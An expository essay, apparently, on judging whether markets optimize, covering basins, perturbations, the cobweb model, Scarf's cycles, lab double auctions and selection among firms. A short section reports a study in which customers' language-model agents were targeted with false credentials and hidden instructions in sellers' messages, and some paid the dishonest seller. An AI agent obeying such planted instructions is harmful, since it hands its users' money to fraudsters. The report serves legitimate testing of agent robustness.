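A target can come from theory or from past prices. A theory of costs might predict that a loaf of bread sells within 5p of the total cost of its flour, wages and rent. This target rises when flour gets more expensive, as the equilibrium does. But if the theory is wrong, the market may fail the test even if its price is strongly pulled towards another level. Using the range of prices in the two years before a shock as the target requires no theory, but it will mislead if costs have changed since.

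A market that returns to a narrow target provides better evidence of optimization, because a narrow target is easier to miss. The target is too wide if the comparison process ends up there about as often as the market does.

#### Perturbations

If a flood closes the road to the mill, the price of bread rises, then falls again when the water goes down. This shows nothing about competition, because the cause of the high price went away by itself. A bakery closing permanently is a better test, because other sellers have to bring the price back down. A permanent tax on bread can't test whether the price returns to its old level, because the tax changes the equilibrium.

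Small pushes happen often, but they are hard to tell from ordinary weekly variation. The rare large ones show how far the basin extends. *Approximate Topological Optimization using Multi-Mode Estimation for Robot Motion Planning* (2021) defines a basin's radius as the largest distance from the end point within which every starting point still leads there. An observer of a bread market could similarly commit to the claim that the price recovers from any push of up to 50p. The claim should cover pushes in both directions, because a high price attracts new bakers and a very low one may drive existing bakers out.

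#### Time horizon

The horizon must be longer than the slowest step in the recovery. If a new bakery takes a year to open, a market that works well will fail a six-month test. But if the observer waits for decades, it may no longer be the same market.

The observer also needs a rule for deciding when a price has settled. A price that falls from £1.60 to 80p passes through £1.20, and someone who stopped watching that week would wrongly report a recovery. The robot paper deals with a similar problem, in which a planning program can seem to have finished when it has only taken a small step. It therefore counts a path as settled only if the path stays close to the end point for a set number of steps. A horizon is probably too short if one more month would change the result.

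#### Comparison process

The simplest comparison is a random walk. Suppose the price in many towns starts at 70, on a scale from 0 to 100, and rises or falls by 10 each month on the flip of a coin. After six months, 15 of the 64 equally likely sequences of flips leave it at 50. Nearly a quarter of the towns would therefore, by chance, seem to have recovered from a shock of 20, so one recovery is weak evidence.

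Ruling out luck doesn't show that competition brought the price back. The owner of a town's only bakery may also return to the usual price after a mistake, because she always adds the same margin to her costs. The observer should compare towns that have several bakeries with towns that have one, and check whether competing bakeries have a different target price or return to it faster. Comparing against a model that anything would beat, such as one in which bakers set prices at random every morning, is useless.

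### Four ways to make any process pass

The easiest way to get a positive verdict is to choose the target after seeing the outcome, as someone could with the thirty coin flips. *Defining optimization* and *Introduction to optimization* both note that this works for any path a system might take. If the data already exist, an observer can guard against this by using half of the towns to choose the target and the other half to test it.

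Another way to inflate the score is to add dimensions that always collapse. Suppose a baker can have anything from 0 to 127 unsold loaves at closing time and throws them all away overnight. Adding this number to the description multiplies the basin by 128 and leaves the target set the same size, so the market gains 7 bits even if its price doesn't tend toward any particular value. One reader of Flint's definition objected that with enough dummy dimensions, any system can look like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. The reader suggested requiring the simplest adequate description, but conceded that observers might still disagree about which one that is. A more practical check is to subtract the score of a comparison process, in this case a model without competition. The baker throws the loaves away with or without rivals, so both scores gain the same 7 bits and the difference between them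 stays the same.

Counting only survivors has a similar effect. Suppose storms hit ten towns. In six, the price of bread returns to normal within a year. In the other four, every bakery closes and nobody records prices any more. A study that requires a full year of prices will find six recoveries out of six, when the right figure is six out of ten. The study therefore has to use a list of towns made before the storms. A participant in *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?* argued that when a political or financial system collapses, any optimization has failed. He added that anyone who thinks the collapse helped to optimize a larger system should explain how. Without that explanation, they have only redrawn the system's boundary to save the claim.

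The last trick is to say that every disturbance the system failed to recover from was "outside the basin". This is sometimes true, since a ball kicked over the ridge has left the valley. But if the observer draws the edge of the basin wherever the first failure occurs, no failure can count against the claim. An observer who named an edge beforehand may move it after a failure, but has to accept a lower score and test the new edge with new shocks. If the claimed basin is prices from 0 to 100 and the target is 49 to 51, the score is log₂(100/2), or 5.6 bits. If prices turn out to return only from between 40 and 60, the score drops to log₂(20/2), or 3.3 bits.

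### A worked example

Farmers decide how much to plant long before they know what the harvest will sell for. In *The Cobweb Theorem*, Ezekiel (1938) set out a model of such markets, in which supply depends on an earlier price and demand on the current one. In *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*, Poitras (2023) writes that Ezekiel credited the theory to Umberto Ricci, Jan Tinbergen and Henry Schultz, who apparently worked it out independently in 1930.

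Suppose buyers want 100 − pₜ units in year t, where pₜ is that year's price. Farmers expect last year's price to continue, so they supply s × pₜ₋₁ + 50(1 − s) units. The number s is the extra quantity they grow for each extra unit of price, and the constant puts the equilibrium at 50 whatever s is. Each year the price settles where buyers take the whole harvest:

100 − pₜ = s × pₜ₋₁ + 50(1 − s)

which rearranges to

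pₜ − 50 = −s × (pₜ₋₁ − 50)

Each year's deviation from 50 is therefore −s times the last one. The terms of the test are as follows.

| Choice | In this example |
| --- | --- |
| System boundary | Farmers and buyers, with no storage and no government purchases |
| Configuration space | The price, from 0 to 100 |
| Target set | Prices from 49 to 51 |
| Perturbation | One push, from 50 to 70 |
| Time horizon | Ten harvests, with the price inside the target for at least the last three |
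| Comparison process | A price that stays wherever the push leaves it |

If every price in the range leads to the target, the narrowing is log₂(100/2) = log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. The prices after the push depend on s:

| Harvest | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the push) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 26 |
| 2 | 55 | 70 | 78.8 |
| 3 | 47.5 | 30 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 51.3 | 70 | 91.5 |
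| 5 | 49.4 | 30 | 0.2 |

With s = 0.5, a price of 70 leads farmers to grow 60 units, which buyers will take only at a price of 40. The deviation halves with each harvest and is about 0.6 after five, so the market passes. Even from a price of 0 or 100, the market would reach the target by the sixth harvest, so it scores the full 5.6 bits.

With s = 1.2, the deviation grows by a fifth every year and reaches about 50 after five harvests, so the market fails the test. The formula would next give a price of about 110, at which nobody would buy anything. If we add the rule that neither the price nor the harvest can fall below zero, the price ends up alternating between 0 and 100 from every starting price except exactly 50. So this market has an attractor, but it's a cycle that nobody named in advance. Someone who notices the cycle only now would need another shock to test it.

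With s = 1, the price alternates between 70 and 30 forever. This cycle isn't an attractor, because a further push from 70 to 75 would turn it into a permanent cycle between 75 and 25. But the average over any two successive years is 50, so an observer who recorded only two-year averages would think the price was constant.

Like the two towns' labour markets, these three markets have the same equilibrium but don't all return to it. A market with s = 0.9 fails this test because the horizon is only ten harvests. It is still 7 away from equilibrium at that point, but would reach the target at the 29th harvest.

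#### Potatoes and expectations

Ricci applied this reasoning to the economist Henry Moore's estimates for American potatoes. Each year, the deviation from equilibrium is multiplied by the slope of supply divided by the slope of demand. Moore's slopes were 0.801 and 0.702, which gives a factor of 1.14, so a disturbance would double in about five years. Moore had not noticed this. Ricci concluded that the equilibrium, "once broken, is lost forever", but he also showed that a slightly different supply curve would give a steady cycle or a shrinking one. An error of about an eighth in one estimated slope would be enough to reverse his conclusion. Where the records allow it, observing prices after a shock is therefore safer than inferring stability from estimated curves.

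The model also depends heavily on the assumption that farmers expect last year's price to continue. Poitras describes how later economists replaced this assumption, first with expectations that adapt gradually and then with "rational" ones, which use all the available information. Suppose the farmers in the market with s = 1.2 move their expectation only halfway towards the latest price each year. After the push to 70 they expect 60, and the following prices are 38, 51.2 and 49.9. The market that failed before now recovers in three harvests, with the same supply and demand curves. The next price now depends on what farmers expected before as well as on the latest price, so the configuration space has to include their expectations.

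Ezekiel took the cobweb model as evidence that, even under pure competition, no "automatic self-regulating mechanism" ensures full use of resources. How often real markets behave like the model is an empirical question, and Ezekiel cautioned that not all commodity cycles are cobwebs.

### Four possible verdicts

One possible verdict is a single strong pull, meaning that the system returns to the same small target set within the horizon after every push on the list, as the market with s = 0.5 does.

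A system may also tend towards a wide target set. Suppose bread could sell at any price within a range of £1, and bakers change their prices only when they are more than 20p above or below cost. The price always returns to a band 40p wide, but within the band it stays wherever the last disturbance left it. This narrows the range of prices by log₂(100/40), or 1.3 bits. Competition then rules out extreme prices, but chance or someone's decision determines the price within the band.

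A system with several attractors recovers from small pushes but settles somewhere else after large ones. On a street where each shopkeeper opens on Sundays only if most of the others do, "all open" and "all closed" can both last. If one shop changes, it soon changes back, but if more than half of the shops change at once, the rest follow. An observer who tried only small pushes would report a single strong attractor.

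The remaining verdict is drift, which means the system stays wherever a push leaves it. The number of taxis drifts in the city where licences lapse. So does the size of the price swings in the market with s = 1, even though the price itself keeps moving.

Each verdict holds only for the variables and disturbances in the test. Grimm and Wissel warn against inferring from one stability property in one situation that a whole system is stable. A steady bread price, for example, doesn't show that the quality of the bread is steady.

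Some of the verdicts are hard to tell apart after a single shock. A price that settles 15p above its old level could be in a wide target set, at a rival attractor, or drifting. Repeated shocks help, because the final prices will scatter across a wide target set but cluster around rival attractors. A slow pull also looks like drift for the first few years. An observer who can't wait 29 harvests can combine the first few harvests after many separate shocks. With s = 0.9, the average size of the deviation shrinks by a tenth each year, whereas under drift it doesn't shrink.

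## Testing whether prices settle and recover

Prices are the easiest part of competition to test in this way because they change quickly and anyone can record them. Economists have also run small laboratory markets for more than sixty years, in which the experimenter knows the equilibrium before trading starts and can disturb the market on purpose. Theory correctly predicted, before the experiments, that prices in some of these markets would fail to settle.

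### When prices have to settle

Walras's rule, that a shortage raises a price and a surplus lowers it, extends to many goods. If fᵢ(p) is the excess demand for good i at prices p (the amount people want minus the amount there is), the rule is

dpᵢ/dt = fᵢ(p)

Only relative prices matter, because doubling every price doubles both the value of people's own goods and the cost of everything they buy. Everyone spends exactly what their own goods are worth, so the excess demands, valued at current prices, add up to zero. This is Walras's law, and it means that a shortage of one good always comes with a surplus of another.

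In 1960, Scarf could list only a few cases in which economists knew that this rule leads to an equilibrium from every starting point. One is an economy with two goods, which has a single relative price. That price moves along a line, so it can't get past an equilibrium without stopping there. Prices can circle an equilibrium only if there are at least two relative prices, and so at least three goods.

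The most important case is the one in which all goods are gross substitutes. Block, Arrow and Hurwicz proved in *On the Stability of the Competitive Equilibrium, II* (1959) that prices then reach equilibrium from any starting point. Goods are gross substitutes if a rise in the price of one increases the excess demand for every other, as when more expensive butter makes people buy more margarine. "Gross" means that the condition covers the whole effect of a price change, including its effect on what people can afford.

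An example with three goods shows why the condition is enough. Suppose the equilibrium prices of tea, coffee and cocoa are £1 each, and their actual prices are £1.30, £1.10 and 90p. Since only relative prices matter, £1.30 for all three would also be an equilibrium. To get from there to the actual prices, we cut coffee to £1.10 and cocoa to 90p. Each cut draws people away from tea, so tea is in surplus and its price falls. The same reasoning, starting from 90p for all three, shows that cocoa is in shortage and its price rises. At every moment, the price that is highest relative to its equilibrium level falls and the lowest rises, so the gap between them keeps closing until relative prices reach equilibrium.

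Under these assumptions, the basin of attraction includes every set of positive prices, and the target set is a single set of relative prices, so the market reaches the same relative prices from any positive starting point. But the condition is strict. It fails for goods that people use together, such as printers and ink. It can also fail when a higher price makes the owners of a good richer, since they may then keep more of it for themselves.

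### Scarf's three-good economy

Scarf's simplest example has both of these features. Goeree and Lindsay, in *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium*, call its three goods apples, bananas and coconuts. Suppose Ann owns one apple and wants apples and bananas in equal amounts, so an extra apple without a banana is worth nothing to her. Ben owns one banana and wants bananas and coconuts in equal amounts. Cat owns one coconut and wants coconuts and apples in equal amounts.

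Ann's apple is worth p_A, so she can afford q apples and q bananas, where q × (p_A + p_B) = p_A. She therefore keeps p_A/(p_A + p_B) of her apple and sells the rest, which is p_B/(p_A + p_B). By the same reasoning, Cat wants p_C/(p_A + p_C) of an apple. The excess demand for apples is

f_A = p_C/(p_A + p_C) − p_B/(p_A + p_B)

If every price is 1, Cat wants half an apple and Ann sells half. Bananas and coconuts work the same way, and this is the only equilibrium.

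If coconuts are used as money, with their price fixed at 1, and the price of apples is pushed up to 1.5, Cat wants only 0.4 of the apple. But Ann is now richer and keeps more of it, so she sells only 0.4. The apple market clears at the wrong price, so nothing pushes the price back. The disturbance moves to the banana market, where Ann now wants 0.6 of a banana and Ben sells only 0.5, so the price of bananas rises.

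As bananas get more expensive, Ann has to sell more of her apple to pay for them, and the price of apples starts to fall. By the time it is back at 1, bananas cost 1.5. The apple price keeps falling, because Ann is selling 0.6 of an apple and Cat wants only 0.5. It reaches about 0.57 before rising again. Eventually apples cost 1.5 and bananas cost 1, exactly as they did just after the push, and the cycle repeats.

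Scarf proved that prices can never spiral in to the equilibrium. When all three prices adjust, the rule keeps both the sum of their squares and their product constant. Suppose the squares add up to 3. At the equilibrium the product is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and at any other prices with the same sum of squares it is smaller. If the product starts at 0.8, it stays at 0.8, so prices never reach the equilibrium. If the price of coconuts is fixed, a slightly different quantity stays constant, and prices still never reach the equilibrium.

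The size of the swings drifts, as it does in the farm market with s = 1, so these circles are not attractors either.

The tastes in this example are extreme, and Scarf expected readers to blame them for the result. So he constructed a class of economies with smoother tastes, in which people will accept more of one good in place of another. Near the equilibrium in these economies, a higher price for a good increases the excess demand for it, because its owners grow richer and want more of it. Prices that start near the equilibrium therefore move away from it and end up in a repeating cycle. Small changes to people's tastes or to what they own don't restore stability. Scarf concluded that instability is "a relatively common phenomenon", though he allowed that such patterns of taste might not occur in reality, or that the adjustment rule might be wrong.

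Kumar and Shubik (2004), in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, showed that an equilibrium can be unstable under one price-adjustment rule and stable under another. The mathematician Stephen Smale proposed a rule that changes all the prices together so that every excess demand shrinks at the same rate. Goeree and Lindsay prove that under Smale's rule the apple and banana prices go straight to 1. But the rule requires knowing how demand for each good would respond to a change in every price, which nobody in an ordinary market knows.

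In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that the usual assumptions about individuals place few limits on a market's excess demands. For any smooth pattern of excess demands that obeys Walras's law and depends only on relative prices, there is a group of sensible consumers, each buying what they like best within their budget, whose demands add up to that pattern as long as no price gets close to zero. Prices that respond to excess demand can therefore follow almost any set of paths, including ones that circle, spiral or get stuck, even when every consumer is rational. Proving that prices must settle requires a further assumption about how people's tastes and possessions combine.

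The theorem doesn't show how often real populations have awkward tastes. To study this, Crockett, Friedman and Oprea (2017) built laboratory economies from naturally occurring preferences in *Aggregation and convergence in experimental general equilibrium economies*. They later reported that trouble is common when people in an economy are alike, but becomes less common as they become more diverse. This is encouraging for large, varied markets, though Scarf's example is still a warning about markets where a few kinds of trader depend on one another in a ring.

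### Single markets in the laboratory

To test whether prices settle and recover in a market of real people, an experimenter has to know what the participants want. The usual method is to pay them according to how many units they hold at the end of the period. A participant who ends with x units might receive 100x − x² cents, so each further unit is worth less than the last. At a price of 40 cents per unit, this participant does best by buying 30 units. The experimenter can calculate every buyer's and seller's best response this way, add them up and find the equilibrium in advance, while each participant knows only their own payments.

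Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, modelled most of his experiments on organized stock, bond and commodity exchanges, which he thought were most likely to meet the theory's conditions. These experiments used a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and a trade happens as soon as someone accepts. Each participant could trade only one unit per period, and the market then reopened for another period on the same terms. In some sessions Smith changed supply or demand partway through.

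Such a change moves the equilibrium, as a permanent tax on bread would, but it is still a good perturbation because the experimenter already knows the new equilibrium price.

Plott (2001), in *Equilibrium, Equilibration, Information and Multiple Markets*, describes the same result in a later, larger market, a session in which more than ninety people traded over the internet. The equilibrium stayed constant for several periods, then rose, and fell near the end. Prices followed each change after a brief delay. The participants' trading periods overlapped, so they were not all forced to settle at once by a common closing time. Plott also cites experiments in which the equilibrium changed at random from one period to the next and trading was costly, and the theory still predicted prices fairly well. Even in markets where the cobweb model predicts growing swings, the swings started small and soon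 died out.

Convergence seems to depend heavily on repetition. Plott describes it happening over a series of trading days, each starting afresh except that traders remember the day before. Prices therefore move towards equilibrium partly because traders learn, and might not do so in a market that opened only once.

#### Two stable prices

Plott's most revealing single market had a supply curve that bends backwards, as in the town where workers offer fewer hours when the wage rises. The market had three equilibria. In theory, the price should return to the highest or lowest equilibrium after a small push away from it, but move further away from the middle one.

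Prices settled at the highest equilibrium. Plott then changed demand so that this price became unstable, with one stable equilibrium above it and another below. Prices rose to the upper equilibrium. Next he imposed a price ceiling just under the unstable price. Prices hit the ceiling and then fell well below it, to the lower equilibrium. The ceiling was no longer holding them down, so under Walras's rule they should have stayed there when he removed it. Instead, they jumped back above the unstable price.

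The market had more than one attractor, and the theory correctly predicted where they were, but it was wrong about the edge of the basin. Traders who remember higher prices, or hear that a price ceiling has been removed, may try a price beyond that edge even if nothing has pushed the price there.

The experiment also helps to settle which adjustment rule to use. Alfred Marshall, another nineteenth-century economist, thought the quantity adjusts first, and rises when buyers would pay more for one more unit than sellers need to receive. With a backward-bending supply curve, Marshall's rule and Walras's rule give opposite predictions about which equilibria are stable, and Walras's was correct in this experiment. Plott reports that Marshall's does better when a curve slopes the wrong way for a different reason, such as a fad that makes people want a good more because others are buying it. To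 tell whether a price will recover, an observer therefore has to know both the shape of the curves and what caused it.

Walras's own mechanism performs badly in experiments. Negishi noted in a survey of the field that most of the early theory assumes nobody trades until prices have reached equilibrium. When experimenters have a crier announce prices and collect orders under this rule, participants aren't bound by their orders, so they misreport what they want in the hope of a better price. Plott says that many such experiments with several goods never converged and produced no successful trades. Double auctions work much better, even though people in them constantly trade at prices away from equilibrium.

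### Scarf's economy with real traders

Anderson, Plott and colleagues (2004) ran Scarf's economy as a double auction in *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium*. The test is unusually clean because tastes and equilibrium prices are the same in every case, so the theory's predictions differ only with who starts out with what. If each person begins with the one good they have no use for, prices should converge. If each begins with one of the two goods they want, prices should circle the equilibrium in one direction, and if each begins with the other, in the opposite direction.

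To see why, suppose Ann starts with the coconut, Ben with the apple and Cat with the banana. If the price of apples rises to 1.5, Ben gets richer, but he doesn't want apples, so he still sells his whole apple. Ann and Cat now want 0.4 of an apple each, so a fifth of the apple goes unsold and the price of apples falls straight away.

All three predictions came true. Plott describes repeats of the experiment with fifteen people, five of each type, and equilibrium prices of 40 and 20. In the version predicted to converge, one price started low, rose to about twice its equilibrium level, and was almost exactly at equilibrium by the fourth period. In the other two versions, average prices circled the equilibrium, anticlockwise or clockwise as predicted.

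Goeree and Lindsay repeated the anticlockwise version in six sessions, again with fifteen people in each. Most sessions had fifteen four-minute periods. From one period to the next, average prices moved round in the predicted direction 79 times out of 85. In the last seven periods of each session, 42 periods in all, average prices were never within 3.5 of both equilibrium prices at once. A model in which prices head straight for equilibrium correctly predicted the direction of only 47 per cent of the price changes within periods, which is worse than guessing. Excess demand correctly predicted the direction of 67 per cent of the changes in one market and 58 per cent in the other.

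Fifteen periods may be too few to tell whether prices are circling or slowly spiralling. Plott considered the question open in 2001, and some early estimates suggested that prices were slowly moving inwards. In *Divergence and Convergence in Scarf Cycle Environments*, Gillen, Hirota and colleagues (2018) then tested versions of the economy in which prices should spiral outwards, and found that prices did. This result is hard to reconcile with a slow but general pull towards equilibrium.

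Circling prices held participants' earnings to 77 per cent of the most they could have earned together. Goeree and Lindsay calculate that participants would earn 67 per cent even if prices were completely wrong, so they captured 31 per cent of the possible gain above that baseline. Circling prices also favoured whoever happened to own the right good, and one type of participant took about half of all earnings while another took a fifth.

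Goeree and Lindsay then ran six more sessions, changing only how the market worked. Each participant stated how much they would buy at each price on a list. A computer added up these schedules, found the prices at which every market cleared, and carried out the trades. Participants earned 95 per cent of the maximum, divided almost equally among the three types. Prices averaged 40.6 and 22.2, close to the predicted 40 and 20.

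The new market was much better at reaching equilibrium, but it's less clear that it would return there after a disturbance. It computes its prices all at once, like a sealed-bid auction. Prices were also near equilibrium in the first period, so they had little room to converge, and nobody disturbed them afterwards. Goeree and Lindsay prove that prices would reach equilibrium over several periods even if people based their plans only on the previous period's prices. This is a theoretical reason to expect recovery, which an experimenter could test by forcing one period's prices far from equilibrium.

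### Goods that people can resell

In all these markets, people cashed in their goods at the end of each period. Plott says speculative bubbles can occur when an asset lasts for many periods and people can hold it for resale.

Suppose a share pays 20p a day on average for ten days and is then worthless. It is worth about £2.00 on the first morning, £1.80 on the second, and 20p on the last. Someone who expects to sell it tomorrow for £2.50 will pay £2.30 for it today. If people expect a rising price to go on rising, a higher price makes them want to buy more shares, and the price moves away from £2.00. This doesn't happen with bread, because people buy it to eat rather than to resell.

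In 1988, Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams reported experiments with assets of this kind. Prices often climbed well above the value of the remaining dividends and then crashed, although everyone knew how likely each dividend was. Bubbles became less common among traders who had been through earlier ones, but still occurred.

The crash is weak evidence of recovery, because a share with one dividend left can hardly sell for much more than that dividend, however people trade. The middle of the share's life provides better evidence, and there a price above the share's value can go on rising. There is some sign that experience pulls prices toward value, since the same people trade closer to it once a bubble has cost them money. But that pull works over several markets and may be too slow to matter within any one of them.

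### What does the narrowing?

Rivalry among clever traders may not be the reason prices converge. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people in a double auction with computer programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction was that no program could buy above its value or sell below its cost. These markets captured close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade, which LiCalzi and colleagues say is similar to what people achieve in the laboratory.

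Gary Becker had used random behaviour for a related purpose in 1962. Suppose everyone has £10 and spends a random part of it on bread, from nothing to all of it. They spend £5 on average, so they buy an average of 5 loaves each at a price of £1 and 2.5 at £2. Demand falls as the price rises because their budgets are limited, even though they choose how much to spend at random.

An auction adds a comparison between offers. Suppose one buyer values a good at 100, and two sellers have costs of 40 and 90. Each seller asks a random price between their own cost and 100. If the buyer takes the lower offer, the lower-cost seller wins 11 times out of 12. The gain from trade (the buyer's value minus the seller's cost) averages about 56 out of a possible 60, or 93 per cent. If the buyer instead met one seller at random and accepted whatever that seller asked, the gain would average 35, or 58 per cent.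 Comparing the offers accounts for the difference, even though neither seller is trying to win.

Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. This somewhat overstates the auction's role. An auctioneer doesn't know what goods are worth to the bidders, and ordinary markets don't forbid people to overpay. LiCalzi and colleagues describe the programs as "individually rational", which correctly treats the restriction against trading at a loss as a property of the traders. The finding is still surprising, because this restriction is close to the minimum one could require of a trader.

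#### Why random traders miss the price

Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten objected in 1997 that random traders reproduce the equilibrium price only in markets where supply and demand are symmetrical. For example, ten buyers each want one unit of a good and value it at 100, while twenty sellers can each supply one unit at a cost of 40. Half the sellers will sell nothing, and competition among them should bring the price down to 40. With random traders, buyers and sellers meet in random pairs. The buyer bids a random amount from 0 to 100, the seller asks a random amount from 40 to 100, and if the bid covers the ask, they trade at the midpoint.

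The average price is 70. All ten buyers eventually get the good, so the market is perfectly efficient, but the price is 30 above equilibrium. If ten of the sellers leave and ten more buyers arrive, the equilibrium price rises to 100 while the average stays at 70. The average matches the equilibrium price only if that price happens to lie in the middle of the range of possible prices.

Efficiency and price therefore need separate tests. A market can give goods to the people who value them most at prices unrelated to supply and demand. Random trading may explain most of who ends up with the goods, but it explains less about prices. The price behavior it leaves unexplained is a fair measure of what competition among people adds.

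In the example with twenty sellers, suppose the price could be anything from 0 to 240. Traders refuse to make a loss, so every trade falls between 40 and 100, which narrows the range by log₂(240/60) = 2 bits. If human traders ended up between 40 and 45, the total narrowing would be log₂(240/5), or about 5.6 bits. Random traders who refuse losses would also narrow the range by 2 bits, so only the other 3.6 bits come from people reacting to one another's prices.

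The random market also recovers from any push, but only in a trivial sense. If someone pays 95 for a unit, the next price is likely to be lower because each price is drawn independently of the last. Such a market has a wide target set and returns to it at once. To show that competition does more, an experimenter has to change the number of buyers or sellers and see whether the price responds, as it did in Plott's market with more than ninety people. The prices set by the random traders in the example do not respond to such a change.

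### Markets of language-model agents

Software that buys and sells for people is a newer kind of trader. In 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' language-model agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for what they choose. The best models came close to the optimal outcome, but only when the search tool reliably showed them the right businesses. The models did worse when they had more options, and all of them strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so businesses gained more by replying quickly than by making a better offer.

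That bias matters because the comparison of offers made the random traders so efficient. A buyer who takes the first offer to arrive is like the buyer who meets one seller at random and achieves 58 per cent efficiency, however intelligent the messages are. Sellers would also have little reason to cut prices, since replying faster would win them more trade.

The researchers also tried to manipulate the customers' agents, using techniques from false credentials to hidden instructions in a seller's messages. Some models resisted nearly all of these attempts, while others sent their money to the dishonest seller. This tests resistance, which in Grimm and Wissel's terms means staying the same rather than returning to an earlier state. A test of recovery would let a dishonest seller succeed for a few rounds, then check whether trade moves back to honest sellers while the dishonest one is still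 there. The agents would need some memory of earlier rounds, or at least access to other customers' reviews. Human traders brought prices to equilibrium over repeated days because they remembered the day before. An agent that starts every purchase with no memory of earlier ones can't adjust in this way.

The models in these experiments are already old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. But better models would not by themselves determine whether prices recover, because recovery depends as much on what the marketplace lets agents remember as on how well they reason. Whether pricing programs learn to collude is a separate question, since a collusive price can be very stable.

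### Verdicts by type of market

| Market | After a disturbance | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One good for use, traded in repeated double auctions | Prices move to the known equilibrium after a short delay | A single strong pull |
| One good with backward-bending supply | Prices go to one of two stable levels, and sometimes jump between them | Several attractors |
| Three linked markets, where people start with the good they don't want | Prices converge within a few periods | A single strong pull, from the starts tried |
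| Three linked markets, where people start with a good they want | Prices circle the equilibrium or spiral away from it | No pull towards equilibrium |
| The same three markets, cleared by computer from schedules | Prices are close from the first period, and nobody has pushed them away | Good at reaching equilibrium, with recovery still to test |
| Assets that people can resell | Prices can move further from their value | No dependable pull within one market |
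| Random traders who refuse losses | Each price is a new draw from a wide range | A wide target set |
| Language-model shoppers | Outcomes depend on search and on who replies first | Open |

The two kinds of linked market have the same tastes, goods and equilibrium, and their traders compete equally hard, but competition brings prices to equilibrium in only one of them. Anyone who claims that it does so in a particular market therefore has to describe who owns what and how the trading works.

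Everyday markets are harder to assign to a row. The strongest evidence of recovery comes from double auctions for goods that people use up. Most financial and commodity exchanges use double auctions, but much of what they trade can be resold, which is the condition for bubbles. Shops sell goods that people use up, but they post their prices and wait for customers, and Plott says that no other trading method studied in experiments finds prices as quickly or accurately as the double auction. A baker's prices may well recover from a shock, but the laboratory evidence for this is less direct than the success of these experiments suggests.

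## Separating selection among firms from drift

Bread prices can recover from a shock even if the bakeries that survive are no better run than the ones that close. Finding out whether competition also changes which firms make up an industry requires tracking individual firms, usually for years. Many economists have thought that competition does change the mix, leaving firms that behave as if they maximized profit.

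### The market selection hypothesis

In 1950, Armen Alchian argued that firms with positive profits survive and firms with losses disappear, whatever the reasons for their choices. A bakery that found a good recipe by luck is as likely to survive as one that tested forty recipes. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces how other economists extended the argument. Milton Friedman claimed in 1953 that a business whose behaviour happens to match profit maximization will prosper and gain the resources to expand, while other businesses lose resources. If he was right, economists could assume that firms maximize profit even if no manager tries to.

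Alchian's claim was weaker. A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, just as someone wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". In 1951, Stephen Enke went further and argued that active competition leaves only firms that have almost or completely maximized their profits, through luck or skill, so an economist can predict the overall result "as if each and every firm knew how to secure maximum long-run profits".

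*How evolution opens the black box of market competition*, an essay in the newsletter Fresh Economic Thinking, compares two processes. In one, rational firms choose whatever is most profitable. In the other, firms choose at random and the unprofitable ones fail. Someone who sees only the survivors will think in both cases that they are optimizing. A third possibility is that firms choose at random and also survive at random. The survivors will still have some habits in common, and an observer could mistake these for the reasons they survived.

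The essay's example shows how easily this could happen. Four firms have 20 staff each, and the number who cooperate with their colleagues is 20, 15, 10 and 5 respectively. The least cooperative firm is the least efficient, so it closes, and the most cooperative firm doubles in size with the same mix of staff. The number of cooperators rises from 50 to 65. If chance decided which firm closed and which of the other three replaced it, there would be 12 equally likely results. The number of cooperators would rise in six of them, including one in which it would reach 65.

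Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, divide the hypothesis into two parts. The first is that market forces weed out firms that don't maximize profit. The second is that in the long run the economy looks like the standard competitive equilibrium in which every firm maximizes profit. Only the second part specifies a target set, and it doesn't follow from the first.

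### When the more efficient firm loses

Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson proposed a mechanism for the first part. Firms fund their growth from retained earnings (the profits they keep), so the most profitable firms grow fastest and eventually dominate. In their model, prices never change and every firm can use the same technology, so the same behavior is always the most profitable.

Blume and Easley let prices change and let owners decide how much to reinvest, so the result also depends on the owners' patience. Suppose an efficient bakery turns each £1 of investment into £1.10 a year later, and its owner reinvests 90 per cent of that. A less efficient rival turns £1 into £1.06, and its owner reinvests 95 per cent. The first bakery's capital is multiplied by 0.99 each year and the second's by 1.007. After a century, the ratio of the efficient bakery's capital to its rival's has fallen to about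 18 per cent of its starting value.

Let R be the revenue from one more pound of investment, and β the owner's discount factor, the weight the owner gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. Firm k shrinks to nothing if, for some rival h, the product of (βₖRₖ)/(βₕRₕ) over successive years goes to zero. If all owners are equally patient, β cancels out and only returns matter. Firms that maximize profit then drive out firms that use the same technology and keep earning less from it.

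Even then, a badly run firm is safe if it is the only maker of some good, because the price of that good would rise without limit as the firm shrank. And a profit-maximizing firm can win only if the industry has one to begin with.

In 1999, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed that, under uncertainty, firms that maximize expected profit are not the most likely to survive. Such a firm pays its owners everything above a certain reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. Suppose the reserve covers four bad years in a row but not five, and each year has a one in ten chance of being bad. The chance that any given five years will ruin the firm is only one in 100,000, but over unlimited time its ruin is certain. A firm that hoards cash is worth less to its owners but can last longer.

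Friedman expected investors to reinforce selection by refusing to fund unprofitable firms. If every investor forecasts correctly, bad firms never get any money, so there are none for selection to remove. If some investors are wrong, the fate of bad firms depends on whether those investors lose their wealth. Blume and Easley construct an example with two investors. One forecasts the prices that would hold in equilibrium. The other always puts 87.5 per cent of his wealth into an efficient technology and the rest into an inferior one. The state in which the first investor owns everything is an attractor, but she reaches it only if she starts with more than 99.94 per cent of the wealth. Below that, her share can keep fluctuating between about 38 and 71 per cent, and the inferior technology stays in use.

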